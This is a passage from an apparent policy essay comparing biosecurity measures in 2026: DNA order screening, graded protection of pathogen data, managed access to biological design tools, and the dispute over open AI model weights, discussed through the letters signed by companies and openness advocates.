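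In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an outbreak at least sixty times lower than the median respondent did. If the British analysts assumed something near the median, a person in that bottom quarter should consider screening a waste of money. The openness advocates who signed probably think the danger is larger than that, although signing was free and some may not have done the calculation.

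### Protecting a small set of data

In early 2026, a paper in *Science* proposed "biosecurity data levels", which would give graded protection to a small set of sensitive biological data and leave the rest open. The name recalls biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle live pathogens.

In the guide to the Action Plan, Hopkins had described a similar idea, data access levels. Anyone could use the least sensitive data, while users of more sensitive data would have to prove their identity or hold accreditation. Hopkins was most concerned about data on how easily a pathogen spreads and how it evades immunity, which automated laboratories may soon produce in large amounts. The government could enforce the levels by making compliance a condition of research funding or of access to public computing resources. GISAID, a database of influenza sequences that checks who its users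 are, is a partial precedent.

Protecting the data would help with a weakness in filtering a model's training material. Maiwald and colleagues could cheaply reverse the filtering because the missing sequences were public. Nobody could do that with data that had never been public. The proposal is therefore much stronger for data from future experiments than for sequences that laboratories around the world downloaded years ago.

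Scientists who build biological tools worry that such limits would slow defensive work. Knowing which mutations help a virus evade immunity is useful to both a vaccine designer and an attacker. In its submission, the Johns Hopkins center named the shortage of good data as one of the main obstacles to using AI against outbreaks, but in the same passage it urged caution about releasing data that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

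Secure computers where approved researchers can analyze data without copying it would ease the conflict but not remove it. A small laboratory without staff to handle applications would wait longer for access than a large one, and during an outbreak there may not be time to wait. This objection is strongest when restrictions cover broad categories such as "all viral data" and much weaker when they cover only the results of a few experiments on transmissibility.

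### Checking who uses biological tools

NTI's proposal, also from early 2026, calls for tiered managed access to biological design tools. Tools with little potential for misuse would stay open, and users of the more dangerous ones would have to show who they are and why they need them.

Unlike screening, managed access requires some developers not to publish their tools. A developer can check users only while it controls the tool, so managed access to the most dangerous tools means either keeping the weights closed or having each approved user promise not to share them. Openness advocates who support screening can reasonably see this as a different kind of measure.

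The most practical objection to checking users is the burden on poorly funded laboratories. Some tools, such as RoseTTAFold, are so cheap to train that paying one person to check applications for a year could easily cost more than building the tool. Users without a well-known university behind them would also find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. A public body could check each researcher once for many tools, which would spare developers much of the expense, but it would become the kind of central gatekeeper that openness advocates distrust.

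Developers also doubt that the restrictions would achieve much when most of the high-risk tools are already fully open. This marginal risk argument holds for a new tool that is only slightly better than an open one. It is weaker for a tool that can do something no open tool can, and those tools are the most worth restricting. Identifying them before release takes tests that Carter and Teran called underdeveloped.

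Some prominent toolmakers accept limits elsewhere. David Baker, whose institute developed RoseTTAFold, and Eric Nguyen, one of Evo's developers, signed the letter on DNA screening.

### General-purpose weights

Seven weeks after the DNA letter, Microsoft and other companies published their letter defending open weights. Google, Meta, OpenAI, EleutherAI, Lambert's company Interconnects AI and the start-up investor Y Combinator also signed it. People from all of these organizations, including Microsoft, had signed the DNA letter. Anthropic signed only the DNA letter, while Hugging Face, Mozilla and Nvidia signed only the one on open weights, which doesn't mean they oppose screening.

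The July signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". In August, Meta resumed publishing weights with a series of models called Glimmer, trained with the help of its larger closed model, Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). Wang had signed the DNA letter two months earlier.

| Measure | Who would do the checking | People affected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
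| Screening DNA orders | DNA suppliers, with software verified by NIST | Buyers of DNA and RNA | Required for federally funded buyers from October 2027 |
| Biosecurity data levels | Funders and those who hold the data | Researchers using a small set of pathogen data | Proposed |
| Managed access to biological tools | Tool developers or a shared body | Users of the most dangerous tools | Proposed |
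| Limits on general-purpose weights | Undecided | Anyone who downloads a restricted model | No US requirement |

American policy makes the same distinction. The November policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI model developers. A separate White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research covers plans to create a dangerous pathogen designed on a computer, but leaves purely computational work, including building the software, mostly unrestricted. Under Executive Order 14409, review of leading AI models before release is voluntary (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

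The main practical difference is that a DNA supplier decides on each order separately, so it can refuse one customer, serve the next, and correct a mistaken refusal by shipping the order later. A company that publishes weights decides once for everybody. Any limit strict enough to stop the rare attacker from using a general-purpose model therefore also affects the translators, programmers and hospitals that would have used it.

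### What this implies for the four explanations

Different estimates of misuse are not enough to explain why the two sides agree on some measures and not others. Openness advocates who signed the DNA letter would have had little reason to ask for a law if they thought the danger was negligible. Differences in estimates matter most when a measure imposes a large burden. Screening imposes a small enough burden that people with quite different forecasts can support it. Restricting weights could impose a far larger one, so a modest difference in forecasts can change whether someone supports it.

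Openness advocates' distrust of institutions also has limits. Kapoor, Lambert and Skowron asked for a law requiring DNA suppliers to vet their customers and keep records of what they bought. They could not have signed that request if they rejected gatekeepers on principle. DNA suppliers are already gatekeepers, since nobody can order DNA without going through one. Openness advocates seem to resist a gatekeeper for a tool that people use to read, write and program, especially when the gatekeeper is a company selling a competing model.

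The choice of reference technology fits the pattern well. People don't need an analogy to classify a vial of DNA. Martin Hellman, who invented public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie, signed the DNA letter, so a career in encryption evidently didn't lead him to treat DNA like code. Data about a virus is harder to classify, and a chatbot's weights harder still, so analogies have more influence there. But the burden on users could also explain why agreement stops at weights, because far more people use chatbots than order DNA or study dangerous pathogens. The two explanations would predict different reactions to a weight restriction that imposed little burden, such as a delay of a few months for a narrow virology model, but neither community has had to vote on one.

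Some organizations demand more proof for one measure than for another. The DNA signatories asked for a mandatory rule although they admitted that the evidence on AI was mixed, and although no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic with DNA bought from a supplier. Seven weeks later, several of the same organizations wanted protections for AI models to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". These positions are consistent if the organizations demand more proof for more burdensome measures. The letters don't show whether the organizations had in mind the burden on society or on their own businesses, because screening placed little burden on either for most of the companies that signed.
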